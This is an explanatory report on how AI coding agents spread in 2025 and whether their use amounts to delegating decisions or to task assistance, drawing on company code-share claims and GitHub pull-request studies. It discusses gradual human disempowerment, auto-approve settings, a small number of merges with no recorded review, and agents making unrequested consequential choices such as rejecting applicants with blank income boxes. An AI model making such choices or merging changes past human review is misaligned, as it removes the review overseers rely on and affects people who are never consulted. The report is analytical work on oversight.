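# What the 2025 adoption of AI coding and enterprise agents showed about delegation

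## Delegation, task assistance and why the 2025 figures mattered

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A coding agent reads, writes and tests code over many steps. Several companies made coding agents available to ordinary software developers between December 2024 and the middle of 2025. Developers adopted them quickly, and over the same year agents began to appear in other business functions. Some observers thought that humans had started handing decisions to machines, while others thought that the usual work was getting done faster and people still made the decisions that mattered. Both groups could cite the same figures, because the share of a company's code written by AI does not show who decided to use that code.

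### The agents and their release dates

Earlier coding tools involved little delegation. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) sorts AI coding tools by the role that remains for the human. Autocomplete tools propose the next few words or lines, and the developer accepts or ignores each proposal while typing. Later assistants write whole functions from plain-English requests, and the developer checks each function and fits it into the program. An agent takes on an entire feature or bug report. It reads the existing code, plans a change, runs tests and submits the result. The developer sets goals and permissions at the start and reviews the finished change.

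Li and colleagues define agents by four properties: they retain memory throughout a session, plan which tools to use and in what order, check their own intermediate results, and can hand a task to a human reviewer when needed. The last property is in some tension with the paper's description of agents that work with "minimal human oversight", and much of the disagreement about 2025 reflects the same tension.

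Release dates limit what any 2025 figure can cover. Devin was the earliest of the five agents that Li and colleagues follow, and the start-up Cognition made it generally available on December 10, 2024. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code on February 24, 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, described it that day as a command-line program that let the model read and change files and run commands. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code became widely available in May.

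OpenAI followed on May 16 with Codex, which shares its name with an OpenAI model from 2021. *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a research preview for ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and a later note adds the Plus plan from June 3. On May 19 the code-hosting site GitHub opened a public preview of a coding agent in its Copilot product, at first only for Pro+ and Enterprise subscribers (GitHub, 2025). The ordinary Pro plan got access in late June, according to a second GitHub notice (2025). Li and colleagues found no official release date for the agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, so they began counting at January 1, 2025.

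The count ends on June 22, 2025, so it covers about five weeks of Codex and six months of Devin. By then Codex had already opened more than 400,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before a project accepts them. With so many opened so soon after launch, it is reasonable to ask how many decisions people were still making.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

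The answer matters partly because of an argument published in January 2025, before most of these releases. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system seizing power. It holds that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labor and thought. If AI supplies the labor and thought, these systems will no longer depend on people, and voting and consumer choice will lose some of their influence too. Much of the change would come from competitive pressure on firms to cede authority to AI, and people's loss of economic influence could then reduce their political influence. In the extreme case, people would permanently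 lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes.

The paper predates the 2025 adoption figures. It describes a starting point where automated systems for product recommendation, trading and logistics had already taken over a small number of choices, while individual humans guided most economic activity.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to detect the process. Their economic measures go beyond labor's share of GDP, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. They want AI's share of GDP measured separately from those of labor and capital. To measure control over economic decisions, they suggest tracking the fraction of large companies' major decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centered industries.

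None of these measures counts adoption. A company whose agents write all its code could still score zero on the fraction of major decisions if its managers decide what to build, what to buy and whom to hire, while a company with very little AI could score high if that AI approves purchases that nobody checks. The proposed measures also need more work before they are usable, because the list does not define which decisions are major or how much human attention spending needs to count as supervised. The underlying difficulty is telling AI that extends human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues list among their open research questions.

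### Tasks, decisions and consequential decisions

The word "delegate" causes part of the confusion. GitHub's June notice told Pro subscribers that they could now delegate tasks to Copilot, and OpenAI looked forward to developers keeping the work they want and delegating the rest. In both cases, a person hands over a task, and the finished work comes back to someone who can reject it.

That arrangement is task assistance, in which AI does part or all of a task while a person chooses the goal and judges whether to accept the result. The size of the task makes no difference. An agent that works for a day and produces ten thousand lines of code is still assisting if a person judges the code before anyone relies on it. Delegation of a decision occurs only when AI makes a choice that a person would otherwise have made, and no person judges that choice before it takes effect.

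Engineers have drawn finer distinctions for decades. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person makes every decision and the computer only carries out instructions. Over the next few levels, the computer works out options and then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its choice only if the person approves. At level six, it announces its choice and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level seven, the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and it reports less as the levels rise. At level ten, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

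On this scale, levels up to five are assistance, and at level five a person must approve the action. Levels seven and above are clearly delegation. Level six can be either, depending on whether anyone was watching while there was still time to object.

A coding agent usually works at two levels, though. It edits files and runs tests in its own workspace without asking and leaves a log, which is level seven. Its finished change then waits for approval, which is level five. Many agents also have an auto-approve setting, which moves individual steps from level five to level seven by letting the agent take them without asking permission. The final approval can stay in place when this setting is on, so a person may still judge everything that reaches users even if the log is full of unapproved steps.

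Many delegated choices, such as the name of a variable, matter little. A consequential decision has a material effect on people, money or rights, and Colorado's legislators have written a usable list of such decisions. The state's first AI Act, passed in 2024, never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and the legislature replaced its provisions this year. The governor signed the new version on May 14, 2026, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The details remained unsettled in late October, when the US Chamber of Commerce was still asking the state to wait twelve months after the final rules before enforcing them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

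The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about a person's access to, eligibility for or pay in seven areas:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial and lending services
- insurance, including claims
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

Colorado's statute leaves out advertising, product recommendations, content moderation, fraud prevention and the routine sorting of customer service requests. Because it protects individuals, it also doesn't cover the corporate choices that interest Kulveit and colleagues. Any test of their hypothesis should include major investments, so the working definition needs to add large commitments of a company's money to the areas the statute covers.

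Colorado's law is less useful for distinguishing delegation from assistance. It applies whenever an AI output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The statute may well cover a hiring manager who reads an AI ranking, interviews six of the candidates and picks the fourth, even though the manager made the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) draws the line elsewhere, protecting people against decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. "Solely" here comes close to meaning that no person judges the decision. The article remains in force while the EU works on a wider revision of its data rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member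 states had agreed on their position, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that the EU institutions had yet to negotiate with each other.

An employer or lender can pass a test built on "solely" by paying somebody to click. If a reviewer at a lender confirms 300 AI recommendations in an hour, each applicant gets twelve seconds, which is probably too little time for a person to judge them. California's rules, which also start on January 1, 2027, address this by defining human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review adds that the reviewer is trained and does not default to the system's output. These conditions are a fair account of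 what "judges" must mean for the difference between assistance and delegation to matter.

### One software change from request to release

For example, a small fault might stop customers whose surnames contain an apostrophe from logging in to a shop's website. A developer could describe the problem in an issue, an entry on the project's list of things to fix, and assign it to Copilot's agent.

The next steps are as GitHub described them at launch. The agent starts a virtual machine, copies the project's code into it and searches for the relevant parts. It works on a separate branch of the code, adds its changes to a draft pull request as it goes, and records its steps in a log that the developer can read. When it has finished, it tags the developer for review. The developer can comment, and the agent revises. The project's automatic testing and release routines do not run on the new code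 until a person allows it. The developer who asked for the change cannot approve it, so in a project that requires reviews a second person has to review it. Somebody then merges the change into the project's code, and the shop releases the new version.

The table below compares who chose the goal, who chose the method, who did the work, who accepted the result and who could reverse it. The middle column covers the login fix, and the columns on either side cover an older way of working and a more automated one.

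| | Autocomplete | Agent with required review | Agent with automatic merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | The developer | The developer | The developer, or a rule that sends every new issue to the agent |
| Who chose the method? | Mostly the developer | The agent, within the project's written instructions | The agent, within the project's written instructions |
| Who did the work? | The developer and the tool | The agent | The agent |
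| Who accepted the result? | The developer, line by line | A second developer | Nobody; the change goes in if the automatic tests pass |
| Who could reverse it? | The developer | The reviewer before release, any developer with access afterwards | Any developer with access, but only after release |

The agent did the work and chose the method in both of the last two arrangements, but only automatic merging is delegation. A measurement that records only who did the work gives the same result for both. The same five questions apply to every other kind of figure about agents, including those from fields other than software.

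How people accept an agent's work is the hardest question to answer from data. GitHub built some of the checks into its product. OpenAI let Codex users open a pull request or bring the changes straight into their own copy of the code. It wrote that it remained essential for users to review all of the agent's code by hand first, but users may not have followed this advice. Outside researchers mostly see merges. Pinna and colleagues, for example, count a pull request as accepted if it has a recorded merge time. A merge time doesn't show how carefully the person who merged the change reviewed it, and Colorado's and California's conditions are about that review.

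A developer can restore an earlier version of a program in minutes because the project's history keeps every version, but this doesn't undo the effects of the code that was running. If the login fix goes wrong, some customers wait a little longer. If an agent's change raises the minimum credit score a lender's program accepts, restoring the old version does nothing for the people the program refused in the meantime. Merging that change is a consequential decision, even though it looks like any other pull request.

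### When a finding counts as evidence of delegation

A finding is evidence of delegation only if it would be less likely had agents merely been assisting. Most findings about heavy agent use fit both explanations, so fitting delegation is not enough.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 software companies normally let agents' changes go live without anyone judging them. At the other 80, people judge every change. A company picked at random therefore has a 20% chance of being one that delegates.

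Now the company reports that AI writes most of its code. Suppose that 16 of the 20 delegating companies and 56 of the 80 assisting ones could report this. Of those 72 companies, 16 delegate, so the report raises the estimated chance that this company delegates only from 20% to 22%.

Suppose instead that the company's records show most agent changes going live within a minute of completion, with no human comment. Perhaps 12 of the 20 delegating companies have records like that, and so do 8 of the 80 assisting companies, because their reviewers are quick or discuss the code elsewhere. Of the 20 companies with such records, 12 delegate, so the estimated chance that this company delegates rises from 20% to 60%.

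Evidence can also count against delegation. If people at the company reject three in ten agent changes, that might be true of one delegating company and 40 assisting ones, so the estimated chance that the company is delegating falls to about 2%.

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

*odds of delegation after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding under delegation ÷ chance of the finding under assistance)*

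For the share of code, the fraction is 80% divided by 70%, or about 1.1. For the one-minute releases, it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The formula does not include the size of the reported number. If a company announced that AI writes 90% or 99% of its code, the fraction would stay near 1 as long as companies with careful reviewers could announce the same.

For real figures, nobody knows these chances exactly, and they depend on how the figure was produced. If a company counts accepted autocomplete suggestions as code written by AI, a high share becomes still easier to reach without any delegation, and the fraction drops further. The fractions for two findings from the same records also can't simply be multiplied, because the second finding may largely repeat the first.

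The rule also has to be applied separately to each kind of decision. Strong evidence that agents merge their own bug fixes would make it more probable that companies had delegated decisions in software maintenance. It would be much weaker support for the claim that AI was deciding who got a job or a loan, because a company can easily delegate the first kind of decision without delegating the second.

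## The share of code written by AI

Google told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. Devin, the earliest of the 2025 coding agents, was still more than a month from general release, so the figure probably reflected autocomplete and similar tools. Eighteen months later Google put the share at 75%, and agents were writing a good part of the code. Other companies announced percentages during those eighteen months, but they were often counting different things, so the figures are not directly comparable.

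### What Google and Microsoft announced

In the first statement, Pichai (2024), the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that AI generates the code and engineers then review and accept it. On Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), in April, Pichai raised the number to "well over 30%" but described it as the share of checked-in code (code added to the company's shared store) that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions". The second wording is looser. If a developer accepts one suggested line in a 100-line change, AI has generated 1% of the change, but the whole change involves accepting a suggestion.

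On Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi put the share of code written by AI at "nearly half of all code." One quarter later, according to Computer Weekly, she told investors that coding agents wrote about 50% of Google's code and that engineers reviewed it. The percentage had hardly changed, but it now referred to agents rather than AI in general. Either agents had almost completely replaced autocomplete in three months or, more probably, Ashkenazi was using "AI" and "agents" interchangeably.

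Pichai announced the 75% figure in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* traces the share from 25% to more than 50% the previous fall, and then to 75%. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) adds that Pichai called Google's way of working "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* that engineers were still approving the code. The upward trend is believable, but its pace is less so, because the wording changed along the way and nobody outside Google can tell whether the method changed too.

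Microsoft's figure is ambiguous in a different way. In April 2025, at Meta's LlamaCon event, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated AI's share of the company's code at "maybe 20%, 30%". CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, took this as a share of Microsoft's whole codebase. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, took it as the share that AI was generating at the time. The two shares can be very different. If a company has 100 million lines of old code and adds 10 million in a year, AI could write every new line and still account for only about 9% of the total. AI could hardly have written 30% of a codebase as old as Microsoft's by April 2025, so the figure makes more sense as a share of recent code.

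### One month's code and three shares

Google did publish a formula, though not for Pichai's number. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, gave it in June 2024 for the company's code-completion tool:

*AI share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + characters typed by hand)*

By this count, AI supplied 50% of the characters four months before Pichai told investors that it generated more than a quarter of new code. AI's contribution is unlikely to have halved over the summer, so the two figures must measure different things. The formula leaves pasted text out of the total, which raises AI's share. It also does not subtract suggestions that developers accept and then delete.

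Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) gives a later description of the 50% figure, quoting Google's Paige Bailey. She said that it counts code that developers check in each week, that passes review and that nobody rolls back. This is closer to a count of finished code than the number of suggestions developers accept while typing, but it doesn't explain how Google credits a line that AI drafted and a person rewrote.

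The share of code written by AI can depend more on what is counted than on what the AI does. Suppose that in one month the developers on a small team type 6,000 lines by hand and accept 4,000 lines of autocomplete, while a coding agent that works outside their editor writes another 6,000. The team reviews and merges all 16,000 lines. The agent also writes 24,000 lines of throwaway scripts, which search a log or convert a file, run once and are never merged. For simplicity, assume every line is the same length.

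| What the count includes | Lines by people | Lines by AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed or accepted in the editor | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Lines merged into the project | 6,000 | 10,000 | 62.5% |
| All code that ran, including one-off scripts | 6,000 | 34,000 | 85% |

All three shares are correct, and the developers typed the same 6,000 lines in each. The editor count leaves out all of the agent's code. The widest count consists mostly of scripts that a person might never have bothered to write.

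The share can also rise while people do as much as before. If the team merged 54,000 lines of AI code the next month, perhaps because someone asked for a web page to display each experiment, AI's share of merged lines would reach 90%. The developers would still have typed 6,000 lines, and they might have made more decisions than in the first month, since someone had to ask for the pages.

Employers can push the share up too. Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, and Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for a share similar to Google's by mid-2026. An engineer who knows the company tracks AI use has a reason to give the agent a two-line edit that would have been quicker to type.

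### The 90% claim at Anthropic

The best-known forecast of AI's share of code came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify the conditions, the kind of app and the overall design, but many retellings left this out.

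Amodei returned to the forecast twice that year. In September he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people had thought the forecast was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October, in a conversation with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, he called the 90% "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

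About seven months after Amodei's forecast, the AI safety group Redwood Research tested it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood read the forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic rather than to the whole software industry. It concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines of code on a minority of teams, but that the company average was nearer 50%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, even scripts that ran once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

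The disagreement over whether the forecast came true was therefore largely about which code to count in the total. AI's share of merged lines differed from its share of all useful code, as it did in the invented team's month. Redwood judged that most people would take the claim to mean merged code, and that on this reading it was false. Redwood presents its estimates as its current understanding, and they rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check. They are still more informative than Amodei's range because Redwood defines which code it is counting.

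Redwood also doubted that the number mattered much. It guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. It asked Anthropic to publish an exact figure and the method behind it in a formal document, such as a new model's system card.

Anthropic's next official figure came in January 2026, when a spokesperson told the journalist Nolan that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of the company's code and about 90% of Claude Code's. Amodei had given the same company-wide range in September, so the figure shows no increase over four months, even though Anthropic released a stronger model in that time. The gap between this range and Redwood's 50% could reflect a rapid rise or just a broader way of counting. The same month, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty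 much 100%". These differing estimates suggest that even people inside Anthropic had no agreed way of counting.

### An outside estimate from public code

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, avoided the companies' definitions by examining the code itself. They collected 80 million commits, or saved batches of changes, that about 200,000 developers had made to Python projects on GitHub by the end of 2024. They included every developer they could place in the United States and samples from five other countries. They analyzed individual functions, which are blocks of code that do one job, and included a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines.

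The researchers trained a classifier on functions whose authorship they knew. The 4,000 human functions came from code written in 2018, before capable coding models existed, and from collections of programming problems. For each one, a language model described the function in plain English, and a second model, which saw only that description, wrote a new function to match. Because the human and AI versions did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject.

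On examples held back from training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.964. AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a test ranks cases. Given one AI function and one human function picked at random, this classifier would give the AI function the higher AI score about 96% of the time. That is not the same as being right about 96% of functions, and even a small rate of false alarms matters across millions of them. Daniotti and colleagues therefore corrected the raw count:

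*estimated AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 34% of all functions, the estimated AI share is (34 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 30%. This correction works only if the error rates on real projects match those on the test examples. That is a big assumption, because the AI examples all came from three OpenAI models that wrote each function in one go, while developers on GitHub also use other companies' models and edit the output.

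AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of Python functions in the United States by December 2024. The share was lower in the other five countries, at between 21% and 25% in Germany, France and India, about 15% in Russia and about 12% in China. Daniotti and colleagues note that the American figure is close to those Google and Microsoft had claimed. This is some evidence that the companies' figures weren't far off, but the match could be chance, because rewritten functions in public Python projects and checked-in code at a private company are different quantities.

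The study then compared each developer's output across quarters, allowing for changes that affected everyone. Moving from no AI use to 30% was associated with a 2.4% rise in commits per quarter. The researchers caution that they didn't design the comparison to establish cause. They found that code wrongly flagged as AI-written in the years before AI coding tools existed didn't predict output, which makes it less likely that a busy developer's style merely looks like AI. Developers might still use AI more in quarters when they have more work. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the AI-written functions replaced code that people would have written anyway, although commits vary so much in size that this comparison is loose.

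Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title in *Science*, online in January and in print in February. It covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. Its estimate of the American share is slightly lower, at 29%, and its estimate of the associated rise in output is higher, at 3.6%. The larger change is that early-career developers showed no significant benefit, even though they used AI for 37% of their code, against 27% among experienced programmers. Those two usage figures come from *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, published by Complexity Science Hub, where the team is based. The result fits the idea that the benefit depends on a person who can judge what the AI produces, though the study didn't observe anyone reviewing code.

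Both versions provide little evidence about coding agents. The institute dates the 29% figure to the last quarter of 2024 in one place and to early 2025 in another. On either date, Devin was the only one of the 2025 agents that had been on general sale for more than a few weeks. News coverage obscured the figure's date. Nolan's article, for example, reported that 29% of American Python functions "are now AI-written" alongside Anthropic's 70% to 90%, although the 29% figure was about a year old. Running the classifier on newer code would update the estimate, but it would still not distinguish a function that a developer accepted line by line from one that an agent wrote and merged overnight.

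Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, surveyed people who wrote code or managed developers. The 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). This estimate is hard to compare with the other figures because "significantly assisted" is a broad category and few people can recall the origin of a year's code.

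### Who chose the goal and who accepted the result

All these figures measure who did the work, which is one of the five questions about a software change. They measure it only partly, because a line that AI drafted and a person corrected has two authors.

The share of code written by AI is not evidence of who chose the goal. A developer may have asked for each of the 27 pull requests that Cherny reported shipping in one day, or an automatic rule may have sent every new bug report to an agent, and the code would count the same. The share is only weak evidence of who chose the method. At a 75% share, AI has made many of the small choices about how the code works, but an engineer could have settled the important ones beforehand in a detailed written plan.

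Delegation differs from task assistance in who accepts the result. In three of their five statements, those of October 2024, the fourth-quarter call for 2025 and April 2026, Google's executives said that engineers reviewed or approved the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter about software companies, singled out that part of Pichai's 2024 statement as more interesting than the 25%, because Google kept human review even though it has some of the most extensive automatic testing in the industry. The 75% does not measure this review and would be the same if Google stopped requiring it.

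Counting only accepted code also hides how often people refuse AI's suggestions. In the June 2024 data from Chandra and Tabachnyk, developers accepted 37% of the suggestions that stayed on their screens for more than three quarters of a second, yet AI supplied half of the characters. Some developers probably just kept typing rather than deciding to refuse a suggestion. Even so, a company could truthfully report a 50% share whether its programmers turned down most of AI's suggestions or accepted all of them.

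As Bailey describes it, the count excludes code that Google rolled back, so it covers only changes that nobody had yet found a reason to undo. It doesn't show how many changes Google undid or what happened before it undid them.

Pichai said in October 2026 that the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant at Google and that the company now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google*). These measures are more useful for running a business, but they are no better as evidence of delegation, because a team can become faster and produce better code whether or not a person judges each change.

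The share arguably matters more than this, because writing code involves deciding things that nobody asked about. For example, a company that rents out apartments might ask an agent to write the program that reads tenants' applications, without mentioning that some applicants leave the income box blank. The program could ask the applicant again, pass the form to a clerk, or treat the income as zero and turn the person down. Whoever writes that line of code decides what happens to those applicants. In the past it was a programmer, who might have asked the rental manager. Cherny, in remarks about hiring, described the change by saying that "the model can fill in the details", which would include how to handle a blank income box.

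Review doesn't fully answer the argument. A reviewer may approve 600 lines that work correctly without noticing the one about blank boxes. In that case, no person judged the choice before it took effect, so by the definition used here AI made a delegated decision, even though a human approved the change. The risk grows with volume. If Cherny worked an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests would leave about 18 minutes for each, including the time spent requesting it. That isn't much time to find choices that nobody mentioned, though some of the changes were probably tiny and colleagues may also have checked them.

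The argument shows that more AI-written code means more places where a choice can go unnoticed, which matters if people could lose control through many small steps. But the percentage isn't a good measure of those choices, because most are trivial and the few that matter aren't spread evenly through the code. An agent that writes 5% of a landlord's software, including the line about blank boxes, has decided more about people's lives than one that writes 95% of a video game. Human programmers also made unrequested choices that their reviewers missed, so the relevant comparison is between how often reviewers catch an agent's choices and how often they caught a colleague's.

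## Code changes proposed by agents and who accepted them

GitHub's pull request records help show who accepted AI-written code, which a company's overall share of such code does not. They list which account proposed each change, which accounts commented on it, and which account merged it and when. Coding agents opened hundreds of thousands of public pull requests in the first half of 2025, and researchers have used the records to study whether people were still the ones accepting the changes. The main difficulty is that an agent can act through a person's account.

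### How researchers find agents' work

Coding agents often leave evidence of their work, while autocomplete leaves none in a finished program. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the main traces. Some agents have their own GitHub accounts. Others put their name in the branch name, attach a label to the pull request, or add a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message that credits the agent as co-author. Many projects also contain an instruction file for an agent, with a recognizable name such as CLAUDE.md.

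Li and colleagues used some of these traces to build AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. For each agent, the table below gives the trace they searched for, the number of pull requests they had found by June 22, 2025, and whose account opens the pull request. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) describes this last difference between the agents.

| Agent | Trace that the search looked for | Account that opens the pull request | Pull requests found |
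|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch name beginning with "codex/" | The developer's | 411,621 |
| Devin | Devin's account name | Devin's own | 24,893 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name beginning with "copilot/", plus Copilot's account name | Copilot's own | 16,531 |
| Cursor | Branch name beginning with "cursor/" | The developer's | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | A line crediting Claude as co-author | The developer's | 1,509 |

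Codex accounts for 90% of these 456,535 pull requests and Claude Code for 0.3%, but these shares are a poor measure of how many people used each agent. Robbes and colleagues found that Claude Code was the most widely adopted agent on GitHub. Its standard workflow didn't include pull requests until September 29, 2025, so a search for pull requests missed most of its work.

Agents' signatures are also easy to remove. Developers can switch off the commit trailer, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files with a rule against signing commits. More than 40% of the projects with some trace of an agent had no such trace in their commits.

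Even a signed commit leaves out most of what matters for delegation. It contains the finished code but usually not the request that led to it. It also doesn't show whether a developer watched the agent, rewrote half of its code or let it run on auto-approve. Codex keeps a detailed log of each session and links to it from the pull request, but the link requires an OpenAI login and the public can't open it.

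### How widely agents spread

The AIDev dataset roughly doubled in size after its first release in July 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports over 932,000 pull requests in the later version, while Russo counts 930,292 in 116,211 repositories, where GitHub stores each project's code. Only 33,596 of these pull requests, under 4%, belong to repositories with more than 100 stars, the bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. Most research on who reviews agents' work uses this subset, which runs from December 24, 2024 to July 30, 2025. The restriction removes many practice projects in which nobody would expect a second person to check anything, but it also means that the results describe a small and unusually visible part of what agents did.

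Pull request counts can exaggerate how far a tool has spread, because a few people can open many of them. One developer in AIDev submitted 164 agent pull requests in three days, almost as many as the 176 they had submitted without an agent over three years. Counting projects avoids this problem. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025.

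Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Agentic Much?* that 22 to 29% of projects showed signs of coding agent use as of February 21, 2026. They searched 128,018 projects with at least ten stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The lower estimate is a count of the 28,418 projects (22.2%) where they found direct traces of an agent. Of these, 15,467 had an agent's files or a setting that kept such files out of the public code, and the other 12,951 had only commits or pull requests signed by an agent.

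The higher estimate allows for projects whose agents left no trace. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had traces in their commits. If a search of commits misses the same proportion of agent-using projects without such files, the actual number of those projects is about 21,220 rather than the 12,951 found, and the total rises to 28.7%. The researchers call this a very rough approximation, since nobody can observe the missing projects. Overcounting is less of a concern, because when team members checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, no more than 2% of any group were clear false positives.

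New projects adopted agents much faster than older ones. In April 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of coding agents in an estimated 72 to 76% of projects created after late August 2025, compared with 26 to 33% of older projects. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, so their developers were unusually likely to use one.

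A single instruction file is enough for a project to count as an adopter. Of the projects with visible agent files in February 2026, 35% had no detectable AI-assisted commits, while in 19% agents had contributed to more than a fifth of commits since adoption. Even heavy use is weak evidence of delegation, as is a high share of AI-written code.

### Which account started a change and which one merged it

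In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) tried to separate starting a change from accepting it. For 29,585 finished pull requests from the popular part of AIDev, they recorded which account made the first commit and which account, if any, merged the change. They counted an account as an agent if GitHub labeled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "devin", and as a person otherwise.

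Agents started at least 96% of pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% with Codex and Claude Code. Only 14 pull requests in the whole sample, under 0.1%, both began and ended with an automated account. Nine of these involved Cursor, Devin or Copilot, about one in a thousand of those three agents' pull requests. Chung and Hassan compare the agents to junior teammates who do much of the work but have almost no authority to merge it.

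The measure classifies a change by whose name is on the first commit, so the 96% doesn't show whether these agents chose their own work. If a developer assigns a login fault to Copilot, Copilot's account makes the first commit and the change counts as agent-initiated, even though the developer noticed the fault, described it and chose the agent. If the developer gives the same task to Codex, the first commit usually appears under the developer's name, so the change counts as human-initiated. Cursor opens pull requests through the developer's account, but at least 96% of them still count as agent-initiated, presumably because its commits carry its own name.

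The difference between the agents therefore has more to do with how each product's work is attributed than with who chose the task. Chung and Hassan's separate analysis of 34 repositories that had used agents from both groups supports this. Agents started 97.1% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, and 0.3% of those made with Codex and Claude Code. It's hard to believe that the same teams let Devin pick its own tasks but didn't let Codex do so.

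People also seem to have launched the agents. For Copilot and Devin, Russo looked for the person who wrote the task, was assigned it, or was credited as a co-author of the commit. For the other agents, he used the account that opened the pull request. He could identify a launcher for 80% of agent pull requests, and nearly all the rest were Devin's. Owners or members of the project launched 44%, and outsiders with no formal connection to it launched fewer than 4%. Some of these accounts may have been running automatic rules, so a person may not have chosen every task.

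Automated accounts made 54 of the merges in the sample, or 0.24%. In 33 of them, a person had already reviewed the change and the bot only merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review. The logs don't show whether a developer had set GitHub to merge those changes once the tests passed or an agent decided to merge them. In either case, perhaps no person judged the changes.

Chung and Hassan treat these 21 merges, 0.07% of all the pull requests, as an upper limit on the authority that agents exercised by themselves. But when an agent merges through its developer's account, their method counts the developer as the one who accepted the change. The number of merges that agents decided on by themselves could therefore be much higher than 21, and these data can't show how much higher.

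Rejections are better evidence that people were making choices. In the most popular AIDev projects, those with at least 500 stars, Li and colleagues found that 77% of people's own pull requests were accepted, compared with 65% for Codex, 49% for Devin and 38% for Copilot. Projects that accepted agents' changes automatically would be unlikely to reject so many, although rules that close inactive pull requests may account for some of the rejections.

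Acceptance rates are less useful for comparing agents, because agents open pull requests at different stages. A Codex user can discard a poor attempt in private before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft and works on it in public. On October 20, 2025, the tracking site PRArena showed a merge rate of 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Robbes and colleagues point out that excluding drafts raised Copilot's rate to 93.1%.

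### Recorded reviews in the same repositories

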